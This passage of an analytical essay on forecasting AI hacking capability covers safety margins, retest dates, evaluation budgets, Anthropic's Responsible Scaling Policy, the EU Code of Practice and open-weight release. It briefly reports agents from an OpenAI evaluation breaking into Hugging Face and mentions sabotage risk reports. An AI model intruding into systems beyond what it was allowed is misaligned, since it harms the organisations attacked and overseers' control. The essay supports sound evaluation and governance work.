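Private use also makes attribution difficult. Unlike the operator of a closed model, Z.ai has no records of what people do with copies of GLM-5.3 on their own servers, so investigators must rely on traces left in the victim's network or on the attacker's machines. The absence of known attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Nor can anyone simply attribute October's incidents to GLM-5.3, because none of them shows by itself whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

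An open-weight model has helped a defender in at least one named case. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July when agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into it. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, says that systems which stop one attack can help to stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware group can. Both may be right about different organisations, since Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

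A June analysis in Lawfare treated the spread of such models as inevitable and urged governments to focus on securing their own and companies' systems. It has been more right than wrong about the timing. Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders 4.7 months if GLM-5.3 matches it, and longer if it doesn't. Whether that was enough time depends on how many of the 10,000 flaws they fixed before 28 August.

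An analyst could still test Chmura's forecast properly. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The analyst could compare monthly additions before and after the weights came out, separate flaws that already had a fix from those that didn't, and check whether the rise began with GLM-5.3 or earlier in the year. The count would also rise if defenders searched more, so incident responders would need to record, where the evidence allows, which model an attacker used.

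## Turning a forecast into safety margins and retest dates

A developer that tests a model and finds it safe has to decide when to test again. Before the next test, people may find better ways of using the model, and the developer may build a stronger one. Today's score has to be far enough below the danger threshold that neither change would raise it past that threshold by then.

### A worked example

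Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with a time horizon of 40 hours would be dangerous without stronger safeguards. The best current model has a measured horizon of 12 hours, and horizons are doubling every 4 months, which is close to several recent estimates. The time left is

months until the threshold = D × log₂(H* / (g × H)),

where D is the doubling time, H* is the threshold, H is the measured horizon, and g is the factor by which better elicitation would multiply that horizon. If the testers have already found the model's best performance, g is 1 and the threshold is 4 × log₂(40/12) = 6.9 months away. A retest after six months would be just in time.

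If better elicitation would multiply the horizon by 1.5, the model's real horizon is 18 hours and the threshold is only 4.6 months away. The six-month retest would then come about six weeks late.

AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind frontier models in hacking, which gives a second date. If the same lag holds here, and the better elicitation also works on open-weight models, they will reach the threshold about 9 to 12 months after the test. A hospital that needs a year to secure its systems should therefore start now. If it waits until a frontier model crosses the threshold, it will have only 4 to 7 months.

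The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Frontier model reaches the threshold | Open-weight model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| None (g = 1.5) | 4.6 months | 9 to 12 months |
| No gain from better elicitation | 6.9 months | 11 to 14 months |
| Better elicitation multiplies the horizon by 3.4 | Already reached | 4 to 7 months |
| Doubling time of 3 months | 3.5 months | 7 to 10 months |
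| Doubling time of 7 months | 8.1 months | 12 to 15 months |
| Measured horizon 20% lower | 5.9 months | 10 to 13 months |
| Threshold of 20 hours | 0.6 months | 5 to 8 months |

GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon on hacking tasks grew by a factor of 3.4 when Lyptus Research raised the model's token budget. A gain of that size would put the model with a 12-hour horizon above the threshold on the day it passed the test.

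An error in the doubling time matters more when the threshold is further away, because it applies to every doubling that remains. With the other inputs unchanged, AISI's original doubling time of 8 months for cyber horizons puts the threshold 9.2 months away, and its revised figure of 4.7 months puts it 5.4 months away. A developer who used the first figure would have planned for a date almost four months too late.

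The central estimate is also a poor retest date. Suppose a forecaster considers doubling times of 3, 4 and 5 months equally likely, and likewise elicitation gains of 1, 1.5 and 2. Capability crosses the threshold within three months in two of the nine combinations, before the central estimate of 4.6 months in four, and within six months in seven. The earliest crossing is after 2.2 months, so only a retest by then would be early enough in every case.

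A developer can also turn the formula around to find the highest score that should count as a pass:

highest safe score = H* / (g × 2^(T/D)).

T is the time until the next test plus the time needed to run that test and put safeguards in place. If T is 6 months, the highest safe score is 9.4 hours, so the 12-hour model fails. If T is 3 months, the limit is 15.9 hours, so the model passes. But if testing and new safeguards take two months, a three-month interval between tests makes T 5 months and the limit 11.2 hours, so the model fails.

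The formula treats progress as smooth, but capability rises in steps as new models are released. At the same average pace, a developer that releases a model every six months would go from a horizon of 12 hours to 34 with a single release. The new model would score below the threshold, but better elicitation would raise its horizon to 51 hours, which is above it. Developers therefore need to test each new model before release, even if no retest is due, and apply the elicitation factor to its score.

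### Tests too easy to raise the alarm

A developer can retest on time and still miss the crossing if the test is too easy. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) simulates how this happens when evaluators are short of money. In the simulation, evaluators test a new AI system every three months from 2025 to 2030, and horizons double about every seven months. A full evaluation includes tasks that the system solves anywhere from 90% to 10% of the time. In METR's data, a task that takes a person twice as long typically costs twice as much to run, so evaluators on a tight budget drop the longest tasks first.

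Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a system had crossed a threshold of roughly two weeks. METR's method fits a curve to successes and failures. The other method adds up success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, to imitate the common practice of setting a threshold as a share of tasks solved. METR's method detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late or, increasingly often, not at all.

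For example, suppose four levels of tasks carry 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and the alarm sounds at 8. A system that solves everything on the first three levels and half of the fourth scores 8. If the evaluators lack the resources to run the fourth level, no system can score more than 6, so the alarm can never sound.

The simulation probably makes METR's method look better than it is, because the simulated systems succeed and fail according to the same kind of curve that the method fits. Bova also held the curve's slope constant, although it varied considerably between real systems. The delays may be longer than reported, because he calculated them only for runs in which detection eventually happened. He left under-elicitation for later work. Still, the cost problem is real. If cost doubles whenever task length doubles, and horizons double every four months, a full evaluation will cost eight times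 as much in a year, just as developers need to run it more often.

### Anthropic's numerical buffer and its removal

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) measured its safety margin in effective compute, roughly the computing that would have been needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in training methods. It aimed to design tests that a model would fail at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. It committed to testing after every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

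A model that just passes can thus grow 4-fold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the danger level. That margin has to cover any elicitation method that the testers missed or someone invents later. It is small compared with the gains of more than 5-fold that Davidson and colleagues found for most of the techniques they reviewed. Anthropic acknowledged that higher-risk models might need a larger buffer to allow for progress in elicitation.

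The policy allowed for better elicitation in two other ways. The danger level included anything a model could do after improvements that cost less than 1% as much as its training. In the autonomy tests, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, because Anthropic expected developers could easily make a 10% success rate much higher. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of passing.

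After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. The findings, which Anthropic (2026) still publishes, show that the rules were hard to apply. The most recent evaluations were three days late because the teams were improving their elicitation. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. In one domain, the testers hadn't designed the evaluations to establish the 6-fold buffer, and Anthropic said that its techniques couldn't confidently predict a buffer. It judged the risk from these problems to be minimal.

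In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the 6-fold buffer and the 1% rule and extended the three-month interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. That trade-off is real, but the worked example suggests that the longer interval would need a larger margin overall, even with more thorough testing. Horizons grow 1.7-fold in the three extra months, and even perfect elicitation would remove only a 1.5-fold uncertainty.

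Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, has no numerical buffer. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither requirement explicitly covers the discovery of a much better scaffold for a model already on the market, so Anthropic might not address one until the next regular report.

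Anthropic has sometimes used early precautions in place of a measured margin. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This approach avoids deciding exactly where the threshold lies, but it is practical only when taking the precaution too early adds little burden.

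### The European code and other company frameworks

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign must set a safety margin, but the chapter doesn't specify its size. They must also divide each risk into measurable levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The margin must account for improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out the model's full capabilities, safeguards that people might get around, and the accuracy of similar assessments in the past. A company whose earlier forecasts underestimated the pace of progress therefore has a reason to use a larger margin.

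The code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached, and to explain their assumptions. They may give ranges or probabilities and draw on joint forecasts. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining companies' estimates into one for the industry. Averaging would reduce individual errors, but not an error that all the companies share, such as overlooking a new training method.

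Signatories must update the risk report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a stronger model will replace the current one within a month. They must update it sooner if something undermines their case that the risk is acceptable. The European Commission's examples include giving a model access to more tools or letting it use more computing power to answer, so under these rules a better scaffold can trigger a new assessment. In the worked example, the six-month deadline comes too late, so that trigger would matter more.

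According to Anthropic's changelog, its 2024 policy required testers to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the code as requiring state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both likely misusers and the expected use. The elicitation factor in the worked example should therefore reflect the effort a likely misuser could make.

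| Rules | When to reassess | Margin | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4-fold increase in effective compute, and every 3 months | 6-fold in effective compute | Best known techniques |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Every 4-fold increase, or after 6 months of improvements | Informal estimates | Match the efforts of likely adversaries |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, and after certain new models | No number | "Significant effort", without a set method |
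| European Commission | At least every 6 months for the most capable models, and after material changes | "Appropriate", no number | State of the art, matched to likely misusers |

Few company frameworks are specific enough for an outsider to check the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them in December 2025 against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and without that definition nobody can say how large a margin should be.

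These scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also predate the third version of Anthropic's framework. But written promises now have legal weight. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks, since it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to use an "appropriate" margin.

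*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A number that a company can't justify offers false comfort, but dropping it leaves outsiders with less to check. A company could instead publish a range for each input, as in the worked example, and revise it openly.

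### Releasing the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers needs a safety margin that lasts only until the next test, when it can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. A company that releases the weights cannot recall downloaded copies, so its margin has to cover every later scaffold, fine-tune and increase in computing power for as long as the model is useful to someone who would misuse it.

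The weights don't improve, so the calculation uses only the elicitation factor, not the doubling time. If a developer releases the 12-hour model from the example, the model stays below the 40-hour threshold only if nobody ever multiplies its horizon by more than 3.3. Three separate 1.5-fold improvements would be enough to cross the threshold if their effects multiply.

Before release, an evaluator can imitate a later misuser by training a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, fine-tuning it on the dangerous task and giving it the best available tools, and then score how well it does. Like any other test score, this score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

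GLM-5.3, which Z.ai built on the same base model as GLM-5.2, shows how much later training can improve a model. An outsider would have needed suitable training tasks and a lot of compute to get a similar improvement from the public weights, so most hobbyists couldn't have done it, but a well-funded company or government might have. An evaluator who tried only a low-compute fine-tune of GLM-5.2 could easily have missed the potential for this improvement.

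A developer may argue that releasing a model adds little risk if the weights of an equally capable one are already public. The European code accepts a version of this argument for security, and doesn't require a company to protect a model from theft if a more capable one is available for download. Anthropic rejected such comparisons in 2023, arguing that another company's dangerous model doesn't make one's own acceptable. Its 2026 policy allows them, but if a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and an oversight trust must explicitly approve the report.

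Comparing a model with the best public ones makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if people can download a better one. It works less well as a general rule, because if every developer releases models slightly stronger than the best public ones, each release adds little risk but together they can cross the threshold. A fixed threshold for total risk would prevent this.

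### Declaring and justifying the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulators require developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one. Outside experts would review the justifications. If the experts found them inadequate, developers would have to stop developing high-risk systems, even if the evaluations had found nothing dangerous.

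The 4.6-month estimate depends on several of the assumptions that they examine.

| Assumption in the worked example | Can a developer justify it in advance, according to Barnett and Thiergart? |
|---|---|
| A model that fails the test tasks can't cause the harm some other way | Possibly for misuse by people, but nobody knows how for an AI acting on its own |
| Better elicitation adds no more than 50% | Possibly for misuse, if testers can fine-tune a version without safety training and the public can't |
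| The horizon keeps doubling every 4 months | Only with a record of accurate forecasts, which didn't exist in 2024 |
| The next model won't jump from well below the threshold to above it | No |

The elicitation row gives another reason to treat open-weight models differently. Testers can do things to a closed model that the public can't, so their result can plausibly exceed what any misuser would achieve. Testers lose that advantage once the weights are public.

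One objection is that the last assumption can't be justified for any frontier model. Applied strictly, the rule would therefore halt frontier development until the science improves, whatever the tests found. Barnett and Thiergart accept that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified, and argue that development of high-risk systems shouldn't continue unless the assumptions are very probably true. People who think that halting development would do more harm than good, or that less careful developers would carry on regardless, will reject the rule.

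Anthropic dropped its numerical buffer because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be, and Barnett and Thiergart would stop development for the same reason. The two sides disagree about who should bear the risk of this uncertainty. Continuing development puts it on the public, while stopping puts it on developers and those who would benefit from better models.

Requiring developers to declare their assumptions would be useful even without the automatic halt. A regulator could ask for a larger margin or a shorter retest interval when the justification is weak, and reserve a halt for cases where no practical margin would be enough. Reviewers would also see which number the decision depends on. In the worked example, a developer can defend a six-month interval if they assume perfect elicitation but not if they allow for a 50% gain, so the elicitation assumption is the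 one to examine first.

Past forecasts of benchmark scores now provide some of the missing track record, and developers could add to it. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to forecasting each new model's capabilities internally before training, including the chance that the model would reach the next danger level. If developers published such forecasts alongside the test results after each model's release, a regulator could base the next safety margin on the size of past errors.
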